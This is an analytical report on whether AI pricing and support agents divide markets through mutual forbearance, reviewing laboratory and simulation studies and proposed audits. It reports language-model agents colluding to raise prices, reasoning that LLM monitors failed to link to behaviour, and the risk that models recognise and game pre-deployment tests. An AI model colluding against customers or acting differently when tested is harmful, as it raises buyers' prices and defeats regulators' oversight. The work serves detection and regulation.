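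Mixing models has less predictable effects on prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, more than markets of either model alone. Markets with one agent from each of the four companies captured only 2%. A large part of the reason was that GPT-5 nano's prices kept drifting, and markets that included it rarely settled. Two agents can divide two markets without finding a common price, so this instability might interfere less with territories than with high prices in a shared market. But it could also lead an agent to return to a good it had left.

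Larger groups give mixed results too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that going from two pricing agents to five prevented coordination for as long as its experiments ran, whereas pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference. The five GPT-4 firms described above did keep output down, but they chose quantities rather than prices, and one of them took advantage of the others. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), an active third firm that behaved randomly reduced the number of sentences about price wars in the agents' plans from 1,610 to 160. The agents seemed to think less about one particular rival and more about their position in the market, although how much agents write about price wars is a poor guide to whether they would start one.

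A small test with a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna, suggests that prices near the monopoly level can depend on the shared history of two particular agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that two pricing agents settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets. When both agents stayed for another ten rounds, prices remained in that range every time. When a fresh agent replaced one of them, prices were in the range in only 9 of 30 rounds, and when fresh agents replaced both, in 1 of 30. But the fresh agents started well above the monopoly price, so customers paid even more.

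In the two-goods market, a new agent would have no notes explaining why its predecessor had stopped selling one of the goods. It might start selling both, and the rival's response would be better evidence about the division than 50 uneventful rounds are. Operators replace models often enough for this to happen in practice.

### Agents that meet in more than one market

No experiment from late 2026 seems to have put language-model agents in several markets, games or types of task at once and measured whether their behaviour in one depended on what happened in another. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it studies the same kind of agents in two games, one where they share a network's resources and one where they choose quantities to sell. When prompted to maximise their payoff over many rounds and told that one side's gain needn't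 be the other's loss, the agents tended to cooperate in both games, but the games were separate, so this wasn't mutual forbearance.

The two-goods market remains the closest test, but each agent there sets both quantities in a single decision and from a single record, which should make it easy to connect what happens in the two markets. A company that used separate agents for separate markets, or gave one agent a separate memory for each, would remove that connection unless the information were shared some other way. An agent handling billing questions can't hold back for fear of losing technical-fault work if it doesn't know that the same rival is present in both markets.

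## Which interaction structures make division likely

Since the 1980s, economists have run experiments in which people compete with the same rival in several games or markets at once. In a laboratory, they can change one feature of this contact at a time, which they can't do with airlines or banks.

### Two games with the same partner

In 1992, Owen Phillips and Charles Mason had people run firms in two different markets, each with two sellers who chose quantities. *The Divergent Effects of Long-Term and Short-Term Entry Investments on Home Market* (Cracau and Sadrieh, 2014) reports that when the same people met in both markets, the levels of collusion converged, rising where collusion had been hard and falling where it had been easy. Pooling explains the rise, because players can use slack from the easy market in the hard one. It can also explain the fall, if there was too little slack and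 players gave up some profit in the easy market to gain more in the hard one.

Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, ran a cleaner test with 436 students. Each student played two prisoner's dilemmas at once, with either the same partner in both or a different partner in each. In both games, two cooperators earned 135 each and two defectors earned 60 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 216 in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, while the cooperator earned 45 in either game. After three guaranteed rounds, the computer continued the games with a fixed probability, which works like a discount factor.

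Sustaining cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.11 in the easy game and 0.52 in the hard one. If the same partners play both games and punish a defection in either game in both, the two conditions combine into one, and cooperating in both games requires only 0.375. The actual probability was 0.5, so only students with the same partner in both games should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game.

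Average cooperation rates did not differ significantly between players with one partner and players with two. But the outcomes clustered differently, as the table shows for a continuation probability of 0.5. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which 128 new students saw the result of the hard game before choosing in the easy one.

| Both sides cooperated in | Same partner | Different partners | Same partner, hard game first | Different partners, hard game first |
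|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Only the hard game | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Only the easy game | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Students with one partner linked the games. When they had cooperated in both games and met defection in one, 25% defected in both in the next round, compared with 15% of students with two partners. Students with one partner were also more likely to forgive the defection and cooperate in both games (30% compared with 17%).

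Linking games can destroy cooperation. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.2. In the easy game alone, cooperating is worth 135/0.8, or 169, and defecting is worth 144 now plus 15 later, or 159, so cooperation holds. In the hard game alone, cooperating is also worth 169 but defecting is worth 231, so cooperation fails. If the games are linked, cooperating in both is worth 338 and defecting in both is worth 390. A player who expects defection in either game to be punished in both will therefore defect in both, and the players lose the cooperation they could have sustained in the easy game alone.

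At 0.5, linking the games should have helped, yet a breakdown in one game often spread to the other. Players could have avoided this by treating the games separately, and Montez and colleagues call their failure to do so a conundrum. The published version, *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), also finds no increase in overall cooperation.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the average effect. In the 1980s, Robert Feinberg and Roger Sherman found that prices were higher when the same competitors met in every market. Güth, Häger and colleagues (2016) found in *Testing Forbearance Experimentally* that firms active in several markets competed harder. If contact mostly makes outcomes more extreme, some pairs of AI agents could divide everything while others fight everywhere, and averaging over many pairs could also hide the effect.

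### The number of shared domains

Rivals who reason about retaliation can always ignore the links between domains, so sharing more domains never lowers the highest profit they can sustain, and can raise it when the domains differ. But Xu and colleagues found that their linked Q-learning agents colluded less as they took on more customer segments.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the theory describes what patient rivals could sustain, while the simulations show where a particular learning process ends up. In the simulations, division stayed common as segments were added, but prices fell. Adding domains should not lower prices in the divided ones if threats maintain the division, but it probably will if stalled learning does.

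People may find it easier to divide several markets than to share one. In *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020), groups of three ran competing firms for 20 rounds, and some groups had one three-minute chat halfway through. After the chat, prices stayed higher in groups with three or four markets than in groups with one. In one chat, a participant proposed that everyone keep to their own market because it "is easier" than each firm supplying 12 units everywhere. This agreement was explicit, however, so it shows only that territories are simple to describe and follow.

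### Unequal strengths

As in the two-goods market, mirrored cost advantages should make territories easier to sustain when firms choose quantities. Roux, Santos-Pinto and Thöni (2016), in *Home Bias in Multimarket Cournot Games*, tested firms with and without such advantages. 160 students, in pairs, chose quantities for two markets over 20 rounds without communicating. Each unit cost 2 to make, and in some groups firms paid extra for each unit they sold in the other firm's home market. The last column applies the earlier formula for an agent that returns by surprise.

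| Extra cost of selling away | Home sales (competitive) | Away sales (competitive) | Rounds with both at home only | Lowest δ for territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.8 (26.7) | 12.3 (18.7) | 9.7% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 29.2 (24.7) | 14.8 (22.7) | 13.3% | 0.62 |
| 0, markets in the firms' colours | 27.3 (24.0) | 16.0 (24.0) | 28.9% | 0.69 |
| 0, no colours on the markets | 27.5 (24.0) | 19.6 (24.0) | 12.7% | 0.69 |

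The pairs of firms that should have found it easiest to maintain separate territories stayed in their home markets least often. Roux and colleagues find this puzzling and would like to see whether it replicates. Matching each market's colour to a firm may have mattered more than costs, since complete separation was less than half as common without the colours. Without colours, Roux and colleagues treated the market a firm served more as its home market, so even random differences would produce some apparent home bias.

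Given what their rival was selling, firms in all four groups sold close to the most profitable quantity at home but about five units too few away. The gap between home and away sales that costs couldn't explain was around 8 to 12 units before the final round. It shrank by about 3.6 units in that round, when nobody could retaliate afterward, so fear of retaliation seems to account for some of the restraint but probably not most of it.

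Learning can stall even when agents are equally strong, although a small advantage could influence which agent gets stuck where. In the run with costs of 49 and 50, language-model agents also reached a division without a large advantage.

### Visible and slow entry

In Cracau and Sadrieh's experiment with 82 pairs of students, each student had a home market and saw who had entered which market before choosing prices and quantities. If both stayed home, each earned about 2,012 per round. If only one entered the other's market, the entrant earned 2,200 and the other earned 203. If both entered both markets, each earned 307. With those profits, players can sustain separate territories at a discount factor (δ) of only about 0.1.

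Even so, each firm had one market to itself in only 29.5% of rounds, and both firms were in both markets in 52%. The 29.5% is almost the same as in the coloured, equal-cost markets of Roux and colleagues, where firms can sustain a division only if the discount factor (δ) is at least 0.69. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of visible entry, but they show that the critical discount factor isn't a good guide to how often people divide markets.

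Some pairs had to pay 100 to enter the other's market for one round, and the rate of division rose to 42%. Others had to pay 500 for five rounds of access, the same price per round, and the rate fell to 16%. The difference between these two rates is statistically clear, but neither differs as clearly from the rate among pairs with free entry.

A player who declined five-round access couldn't retaliate until the next chance to buy it. Players bought five-round access 77% of the time and single-round access 53% of the time. Cracau and Sadrieh think rivals saw the purchase as a sign of aggression, even when the buyer only wanted protection.

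Slow entry can weaken a division that threats maintain, because the victim takes longer to retaliate. But if agents stay apart because their learning has stalled, slow or costly entry should strengthen the division, because they will try the other domain less often. An operator that has to request access to a type of task for a whole quarter is in much the same position as the players who faced the five-round fee. It might request access to its rival's tasks as a precaution and end up using it.

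### Speed of reply

When retaliation comes faster, an intruder gains less before it loses anything. In the second experiment by Montez and colleagues, a player could punish a defection in the hard game moments later in the easy game. The threshold for cooperating in both games is 0.06 in this version, down from 0.38, according to the online appendix by Laferrière, Montez and colleagues.

When students had the same partner in both games, the cooperation rate in the hard game rose from 42% to 59%. But it also rose by nine percentage points among students who had a different partner in each game. These students had no faster way to retaliate, so faster retaliation can explain only part of the increase.

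For agents that have stopped learning, how quickly a rival responds hardly matters, because they aren't holding back to avoid a response. How often they act matters more, since an agent that handles thousands of customers an hour will finish experimenting sooner.

### The number of agents

In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, three firms needed a δ of 2/3 to sustain territories, slightly less than two firms need in the same kind of market. Each firm also had its home market to itself for the first five rounds, so all of them had experienced separate territories. Yet once the markets opened, groups that couldn't talk rarely divided them. After a chat, 53% of the groups with several markets agreed to keep to their home markets.

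The difficulty for three people was apparently settling on the same plan, since they needed no more patience than two people did. People can sometimes settle on a plan without talking. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk found that bidders for several objects in repeated auctions often colluded without communicating, in settings where collusion could require splitting the market or taking turns.

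Even the prospect of another competitor can make restraint harder. In *Imminent Entry and the Transition to Multimarket Rivalry in a Laboratory Setting*, Mason and Phillips (2016) told pairs of participants in a single market that a third firm had a one-in-three chance of joining after round 25. These pairs competed harder than pairs without this threat, and they continued to do so after round 25 even when no third firm joined.

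A third learning agent can disrupt a division by continuing to experiment after the others have stopped, even without any failure to coordinate.

### Identity and memory across domains

To retaliate in another domain, an agent must know that the rival there is the one that attacked it. Freitag and colleagues varied whether firms could know this by showing some groups each firm's sales and others only their rivals' total sales. Among groups without a chat, 52% of those that could identify an intruder held prices above the competitive level in round 11, compared with 30% of those that couldn't. Average prices differed much less, and the 52% includes groups that restrained output without dividing anything.

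In theory, anonymity shouldn't have prevented the groups from dividing the markets, because firms could punish everyone for any intrusion. In practice, anonymity may still matter, because a firm that can identify the intruder can respond without provoking a firm that didn't intrude.

Rivals that never meet can also affect each other's behaviour through the memory of an agent that competes with both. In Phillips and Mason's *Collusion in horizontally connected markets*, one person sold in two markets against a different rival in each. Compared with separate markets, output rose in one and fell in the other, and competitive behaviour spread through the shared seller more readily than cooperative behaviour. A language-model agent that keeps one set of notes on all its rivals could similarly act warily towards a peaceful rival after a conflict with another.

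Stalled learning needs none of this, since Q-learning agents without memory still divided their customers.

### One agent for ten task types, or ten agents

Suppose two companies can do the same ten types of support work, but each handles a different five alone. A company earns 10 a week from each type it handles alone and 4 from each type both compete for. Each company therefore earns 50 a week, but would earn 40 if both competed for all ten types.

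First, suppose each company runs a single agent that remembers what happened in all ten types of work and is rewarded on the total across them. If company 1's agent starts taking billing requests from company 2, company 1 gains 4 a week. Company 2's agent recognises company 1's agent and starts taking refund requests from company 1, so company 2 gains 4 a week and company 1 loses 6. Company 1 is now 2 a week worse off than before it entered. If company 2's agent takes a week to respond, company 1 does better by staying out whenever the weekly discount factor is above 2/3.

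Now each company runs ten agents with separate memories and rewards. Company 1's billing agent, previously idle, starts taking billing requests and gains 4 a week. Company 2's billing agent loses 6 but can respond only in billing, where it could work at a loss to hurt Company 1's agent. Company 2's refunds agent could retaliate in refunds, but it has no record of the entry and isn't losing money. Since no agent risks retaliation in another domain, every idle agent does better by entering, and the companies end up with 40 each.

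The threat of retaliation in another domain deters both companies only if each uses a shared agent. Suppose company 2 has one and company 1 doesn't. If company 1's billing agent attacks, company 2 can retaliate in refunds, but the loss falls on company 1's refund agent, and the billing agent can keep attacking. If company 2's agent attacks first, the agent it attacks can't retaliate in another domain. The threat works only if the victim can act in another domain and whoever decides to attack bears the loss there.

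An operator could partly restore the link through rewards. In *Competition Within Firms*, Bruttel and Schudy had people run four subsidiaries of one parent in a single market. Groups came close to full collusion when the parent split profits equally, but earned roughly competitive profits when it used proportional shares. By analogy, a billing agent rewarded based on its company's total profit would bear the loss from refunds, but it would still need to learn what caused that loss. A manager who compares all ten agents' results once a month could also restore the link, with a month's delay.

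Work can still end up divided among separate agents because they differ in skill or have stopped experimenting. Separate pairs of Q-learning agents shared customers instead of dividing them, but kept prices higher than one linked pair did. Splitting an agent into ten could therefore remove the threat of cross-market retaliation and still leave buyers paying more.

### Same or different underlying models

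Two agents don't need the same underlying model to deter each other, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. Two copies of one model might predict each other better, but they might also share a mistaken expectation. Learning agents that run identical programs stop experimenting at about the same time, while an agent running a different program might continue and reopen a domain that its rival had given up. In experiments so far, language-model agents have specialised about as much in mixed pairs as in identical ones, although the experiments didn't show why.

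Agents built on the same model can specialise even when they cannot retaliate. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) created a population of agents that share a language model but differ in their prompts, fixed bids and wealth. At each step of a task, the agents whose prompts fit the situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents also pay rent. The system removes bankrupt agents and makes altered copies of wealthy ones.

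Qi and colleagues report that competent agents survived and specialised. Forbearance can't explain this, because an agent can never change its bid, even to punish an intruder. Entry is also easy, because the system sets a newcomer's bid just above those of its competitors the first time it is eligible to act, so it always gets a trial. Agents also profit when a capable successor pays to take over from them, which gives them a reason to leave useful work for others.

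Some of the specialisation was there from the start, however, because Qi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as planner and verifier, and in the financial task gave each agent only one tool. On mathematics problems, the best population built on the Llama-3.1-8B model reached 57.0% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a generalist that used the same model and handled whole problems alone. The average across runs was 43.9%, so the division of labour didn't reliably beat the generalist.

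### Features and predictions

The table compares what each feature should do if threats keep agents apart and if stalled learning does.

| Feature | Threats | Stalled learning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More shared domains | Never lowers the best sustainable profit; can raise it | Division stays common but prices fall | People: more all-or-nothing outcomes. Q-learning: lower prices |
| Unequal strengths | Mirrored strengths usually help | Not needed; may decide who gets which domain | People divided less with cost gaps; language models divided with a tiny gap |
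| Visible entry | Helps price-setters, hinders quantity-setters | Little effect | No experiment isolates it |
| Slow entry | Weakens division if it delays retaliation | Strengthens division by reducing trials | People divided less with five-round access than with one-round access |
| Fast replies | Help | Little effect | People cooperated more, partly for other reasons |
| More agents | Harder to settle on a plan | More likely that one is still experimenting | Three people rarely divided markets without talking |
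| Identity and memory across domains | Needed for targeted retaliation | Not needed | People linked games with the same partner; Q-learning agents divided without memory |
| One agent in all domains | Needed on both sides, unless separate agents share information and rewards | Linked scores produce division; separate ones don't | Q-learning only; untested with language models |
| Different models | Little effect if each expects retaliation | One may reopen domains the other has left | Mixed language-model pairs specialised too |

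## How to tell forbearance from ordinary specialisation

Suppose a company's logs show that one of its two support agents hasn't taken a billing request for three months. The logs would look the same whether the agent expects its rival to retaliate if it takes one, is bad at billing, or has stopped trying.

Forbearance also involves two separate claims: that the rival would retaliate against an entry, and that the absent agent stays out for that reason. Either can be true without the other, since a rival may be ready to defend a domain that no other agent wants, and an agent may stay out because it expects retaliation that would not come.

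### What records can show

An operator can at least use records to check whether two agents are in a position to hurt each other. It could build a matrix of the number of task types each pair of agents shares, as Ciliberto and Williams did for airlines and their markets. But a successful division lowers that number, and two agents that have left each other's domains completely share none, even if either could return tomorrow. The matrix should therefore count the domains in which both agents could compete, meaning those where both have access and can do the work.

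Ability is easier to measure in AI agents than in firms. An operator can copy the agent that stays out of a domain, give the copy a sample of the rival's past requests, and compare its results with the rival's. If the copy does badly, specialisation is enough to explain why the agent stays out. If it does well, the agent is probably holding back or has never learned that it could do the work.

In markets with prices, the competitive benchmark serves the same purpose, as it did in the two-goods run with costs of 49 and 50. But the benchmark depends on whether the agents choose prices or quantities, so an investigator who assumes the wrong kind of competition could see forbearance where there is none.

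### Small price gaps and prices that rarely move

Ciliberto and Williams also applied two screens, which are statistical checks for signs of collusion that don't require data on costs. The first measures the gap between two airlines' fares on the same route. According to the theory behind it, two firms that begin to collude raise the price of the less popular product by more, because a customer who gives it up will often switch to the more popular one, which keeps the sale within the pair. If the popular product was more expensive to begin with, the prices move closer together.

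The second screen measures how much prices move over time. If a colluding firm cuts its price because its costs have fallen, its rivals can't easily tell this from cheating. So the firms may do better to keep their prices steady, even though the firm with the lowest costs then sells less than would be efficient. Ciliberto and Williams measured how much each pair's average fare on a route varied between 2006 and 2008, relative to its mean.

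Both screens showed signs of collusion. When a pair of airlines shared 10% more markets, the gap between their fares was about 1% smaller, and their average fare varied about 1% less.

Similar or steady fares can be a false alarm. Two airlines with similar planes, costs and customers will charge similar fares when they compete hard, and fares will be steady if costs and demand are. Ciliberto and Williams allowed for differences between individual airlines and, in some versions, between routes or in the share of business travellers. They didn't allow for similarities between particular pairs of airlines, and the pairs with the most contact were all legacy carriers. The first screen can also miss collusion, because raising the price of the less popular product widens the price gap if that product was already more expensive.

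The screens are even less suited to learning agents that divide markets. The first screen needs two sellers' prices, but a fully divided market has only one seller. The second would flag every run in Xu and colleagues' simulations, even in segments with low prices, because the simulations ended only once prices had stopped changing.

Logs may happen to contain better evidence. Suppose agent A normally stays out of agent B's home domain, and an outage keeps B out of A's home domain for a month. If A knows about the outage, enters B's domain during that month and withdraws when the outage ends, forbearance becomes much more plausible, because A entered only while B could not retaliate in A's domain.

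### Forcing an agent to enter

In single markets, researchers force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning agents punished the cut for a limited period, then gradually returned to high prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), this response made the result a landmark for competition policy.

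Later work has weakened that interpretation. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price increases also set off price wars between such algorithms. A colluding seller has no reason to punish a rival for charging more, so the agents may be reacting to any surprise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes research showing that the same pattern can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor reward-punishment schemes. A systematic test would have to check every deviation either agent could make. The researchers did this with two possible prices, but 15 prices give too many combinations to check.

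Another difficulty is that ordinary competitors also follow price cuts, which Tran and Yu allowed for in their test. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, doubts that following a cut counts as punishment if it is also the most profitable response at the time. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) nevertheless treats any price cut within five rounds of a forced deviation as evidence of cooperation, though ordinary competitors could often meet that standard.

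A response in a different market is more informative. Suppose an experimenter forces the supplier of good A to start selling good B. The rival, which supplies B, now has an ordinary reason to change its output of B. But because costs per unit are constant, its most profitable output of A is the same as before. If the rival starts selling A only after the intrusion, short-run profit can't explain the timing, because it could have earned another 200 per round by selling A all along.

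This reasoning fails if the rival has limited capacity, like the support agent that turns to technical faults because it has lost billing requests. The experimenter can check for this by removing the same number of billing requests without giving them to the entrant. If the rival then claims technical faults as often as it did after the entry, the entry itself didn't provoke those claims.

The experimenter also needs to know what would have happened without the entry. In a market with changing demand, *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) averages deviation tests over 1,000 simulations, holding fixed the size of the price cut, the agent making it and the initial state of demand. It compares the profits with those the agents would have earned if neither had deviated.

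Finding that a deviation doesn't pay isn't enough to show forbearance either, because sellers gain little by deviating from competitive prices, whether or not anyone punishes them. Frick forced agents to make the price change that would earn them the most in one round. After 10,000 rounds, about 41% of these deviations were unprofitable, although prices were still close to the competitive level.

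### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are made up. An experimenter forces 200 entries, and the rival attacks the entrant's home market within five rounds in 76 cases, or 38%. In 200 placebo periods, which are similar stretches of play without a forced entry, the rival does so 24 times, or 12%. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.38 × 0.62/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.041,

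or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 34 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

The formula assumes that all 400 periods are independent. If the entries came from 20 pairs of agents, with ten entries each, results from the same pair would probably be similar. A correlation of 0.3 within pairs could raise the standard error to about 8 points. The difference would still be more than three times the standard error.

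The forced entries made attacks on the entrant's home market more likely, but the reason is unclear, because spare capacity or a general reaction to surprises could have the same effect. To test for a reaction to surprises, the experimenter could add a second kind of placebo by forcing the entrant to make an unexpected but harmless move, such as raising its own price, and counting the attacks that follow.

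The response may also be too weak to deter entry. In the earlier example of two support companies, an entrant gains 4 a week from a new type of work but loses 6 a week if the rival takes one of the entrant's types in return. If entry raises the chance of that loss by 26 percentage points, the expected loss rises by about 1.6 a week, so entry is still profitable. The chance would have to rise by about 67 points to cancel the gain, or by less if the retaliation lasted longer than the entry.

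Nor does the experiment explain why the entrant had stayed out before, because the experimenter made the decision to enter.

### Testing why an agent stays out

To find out why an agent stays out of a domain, an experimenter has to change something the agent might be responding to and then let it decide whether to enter. The table gives the predictions for five such tests and for the forced-entry test.

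| Test | Forbearance | Specialisation | Stalled learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an entry | Rival attacks the entrant's home domain more often than in placebo periods | Any response is mostly in the invaded domain | No quick response elsewhere; a long intrusion may restart trials in several domains |
| Stop the rival from retaliating, and let the agent know | Agent enters | No change | No change |
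| Hide the rival's identity | More entry, unless the agent expects anyone to retaliate | No change | No change |
| Cut memory between domains | More entry | No change | No change if only records of rivals go; division may end if learned scores are separated too |
| Swap costs or skills | Agents may keep their domains after a small swap, but not after a large one | Agents move towards the other domain | Agents keep their domains at first |
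| Restart exploration | Agent enters, meets retaliation and withdraws | Agent enters, does badly and withdraws | Agent may enter and stay |

The second test is the most direct, but a language-model agent told that its rival can't respond may take this as a suggestion to enter the rival's domain. A control group should therefore receive a message that draws just as much attention to that domain without mentioning retaliation.

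For a language-model agent, cutting memory could mean keeping separate notes for each domain, so that the agent can't connect an attack in one with its own entry into another. For Q-learning agents like those of Xu and colleagues, it could mean giving each segment its own program. Separate programs also remove the spillover between segments, so they can end a division that never depended on a threat.

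A small cost swap is better for separating forbearance from specialisation, and a large one for separating stalled learning from both. Suppose that, in the two-goods market with costs of 40 and 50, each agent's costs are exchanged after the division, so that its home good now costs 50. Each agent would earn 1,250 per round by keeping the old territories and 1,444 from open competition, so the threat of a return to competition could not sustain the division. Under either forbearance or specialisation, the division should then end. With costs of 49 and 50, keeping the old territories would still earn each agent 1,250, but competition would earn only 1,134. Patient agents could therefore keep the division, although the critical discount factor would rise from 0.64 to about 0.74.

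Restarting exploration is a test for stalled learning. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design, and examines how the rate and manner of exploration contribute. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes a related test that holds the rivals' strategies fixed while one algorithm learns again. The retrained algorithm could exploit a collusive opponent with more complicated strategies than a single price cut.

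If an agent retrained in this way enters and stays, specialisation is no longer a good explanation. Forbearance still could be, because a patient learner may find a way around a fixed rival's punishments. The experimenter would have to check whether the rival retaliated during the retraining.

Changing the discount factor may not distinguish forbearance from stalled learning. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Calvano and colleagues classed some high prices as genuine collusion partly because the prices depended on the discount factor. In a divided market, stalled learning can also depend on it, because the spillover between customer segments disappears when the discount factor is zero.

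### Reading the agents' plans

Language-model agents write down their reasons, which should make it easier to tell forbearance from specialisation. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested how well such reasons match behaviour. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds against copies of themselves. Another model extracted the causes and effects that each agent described, such as a rival's price affecting its own. Lee and Park then compared these with statistical tests of which past prices, sales and profits predicted later ones.

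With one rival, GPT-5's account matched its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet GPT-5 captured 56% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. An auditor who looked only for inaccurate reasoning would have given it low priority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the gap and wrote openly about cooperating, but its account of causes and effects scored only 0.68. Across all nine models, accurate reasoning was not significantly related to collusion.

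The comparison can miss threats that work. The statistical tests can detect a response to a rival only if the rival's price moves, and an effective threat is rarely carried out, so it leaves little trace in a price record. In one three-agent run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to all its rivals, but the tests found only one of the six possible links between the agents' prices. The agents may have described their behaviour wrongly, or prices may have been too steady to show how the agents would respond to a cut.

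Lee and Park suggest presenting agents with hypothetical moves by a rival and checking whether the agents' responses fit their stated reasoning. They warn that an agent might change its reasoning if it notices it is being tested.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Riemer, Tosato and colleagues separated reasoning from behaviour more directly, using a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. They replayed past rounds to find the 50 that had moved the agents furthest towards collusion and the 50 that had moved them furthest towards competition. The difference between the model's internal states in the two groups gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from its states as it wrote.

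Pushing one way reduced the share of the gap captured to about 1%, and pushing the other way raised it to 78%. Seven language models then read the agents' reasoning and judged whether the agents were colluding. Their judgments did not correlate significantly with the strength of the push. One judge put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% whether the agents were competing or earning nearly monopoly profits.

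This shows that readable reasoning can stay much the same while behaviour changes, but not that it usually does. Altering a model's internal states could break a connection that normally exists between its reasoning and its behaviour. When Riemer and colleagues explicitly told agents to collude, the agents' reasoning did change significantly.

Agents' written plans are still useful for choosing which tests to run. If an agent writes that it avoids billing because its rival would retaliate, the operator can block retaliation and see whether the agent then takes on billing work.

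### Settings with an innocent use

An auditor could inspect how the program works instead of the reasons for its decisions. In earlier simulations, memoryless Q-learning agents that gave no weight to future profit had little means of reaching high prices. Researchers usually gave agents either a memory of the last round or a positive discount factor. An auditor might therefore look for these two settings and treat them as suspicious when the firm's decisions today don't affect the market tomorrow.

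Xu and colleagues argue that this stops working once customers differ. A firm can then say, perhaps truthfully, that its program looks ahead because it has to learn about an uncertain environment, and that it did not know this could lead to collusion.

Looking ahead served no purpose in the simulations of Xu and colleagues, because prices did not affect which customer came next. If sales data showed the same for a real market, an auditor could ask the firm to set the discount factor to zero. But many real customers come back, and their next visit can depend on the price they paid last time, so a firm with such customers has a good reason to look ahead.

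Similarly, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* finds that checking whether a program's inputs include rivals' past prices may miss collusion, because algorithms can learn "self-punishment schemes".

### Testing agents before deployment

Riemer and colleagues conclude that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. In their main experiment, two copies of the small model sold similar products that cost them $1 each. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. The agents started near the competitive price and played 300 rounds, with 20 runs for each prompt.

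| Instruction | Average price | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit; behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | $2.07 | 1% |

In the last row, the agents charged more than a monopolist would and lost so many sales that they earned roughly competitive profits. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less rational when given more instructions, and they report that similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4. Because a test of profits alone would count this result as a success, they want a certificate to require prices near the competitive level as well as no excess profit. A test for market division likewise cannot rely on specialisation alone, since language-model agents that specialised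 in the two-goods market sometimes left buyers better off than competition would have.

Their other conditions concern how to run the test. The test cases should stay off the public internet and change often. Each agent should face copies of itself and a range of other agents, including some known to collude and some known to compete. The certificate should cover a fixed prompt and lapse if the firm adds instructions or retrains the model.

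Neves and Bussmann, who work on a data project at Brazil's competition authority, propose in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that competition authorities run their own simulations to find conditions that favour collusion. They had Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash set prices in English and Portuguese, and found that the language affected the results. A certificate earned in one language may therefore be weak evidence of how the same agent behaves in another.

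Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that testing in advance can settle the matter. They point out that a pricing program may take in far more combinations of data than any regulator could try, and that its designers could hide the ones that lead to collusion. Like Riemer and colleagues, they cite Volkswagen, whose cars produced lower emissions under test than on the road. A language model might also recognise a test without help from its designers. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal states, because its written reasoning might not reveal it.

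The experiments behind these proposals also use one market at a time, so an agent could pass all of them and still stay out of a rival's territory. A test for that would need to have the same two agents meet in several domains, and to include some rivals that retaliate across domains and some that do not.

### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues would instead examine the data that an algorithm records while it is in use. They measure regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. In its simplest form, regret is the profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout, minus its actual profit.

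Suppose a seller with no costs charges 10 on busy days and 6 on quiet days. On a busy day it earns 100, but would have earned 120 at a price of 8 and 96 at 6. On a quiet day it earns 60, and would have earned 20 at 8 and nothing at 10. Over one day of each kind it earns 160, more than the 156 it would have earned at the best single price, 6. The seller therefore has no regret when compared with any single price, but it could have earned another 20 by charging 8 whenever it charged 10. Calibrated regret, the measure that Hartline and colleagues use, includes that 20 because it allows a separate replacement for each price.

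The stronger measure, calibrated regret, is necessary because two sellers can both have almost no simple regret and still keep prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of rounds, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Every seller's algorithm also has to have low calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if one seller's does, the other can still raise prices for both by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution, without responding to its rival.

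These audits concern prices, but the same regret calculation applies to staying out of a market. In the two-goods example, an agent that leaves good B to a rival selling 60 units gives up 200 per round. Regret is calculated with the rival's behaviour held fixed, so it includes the 200 even if the rival would have retaliated. An agent that has merely stopped experimenting has the same regret, while one that couldn't have made money from B has none. Regret can therefore distinguish specialisation from forbearance and stalled learning without a forced entry, but it can't distinguish those two from each other.

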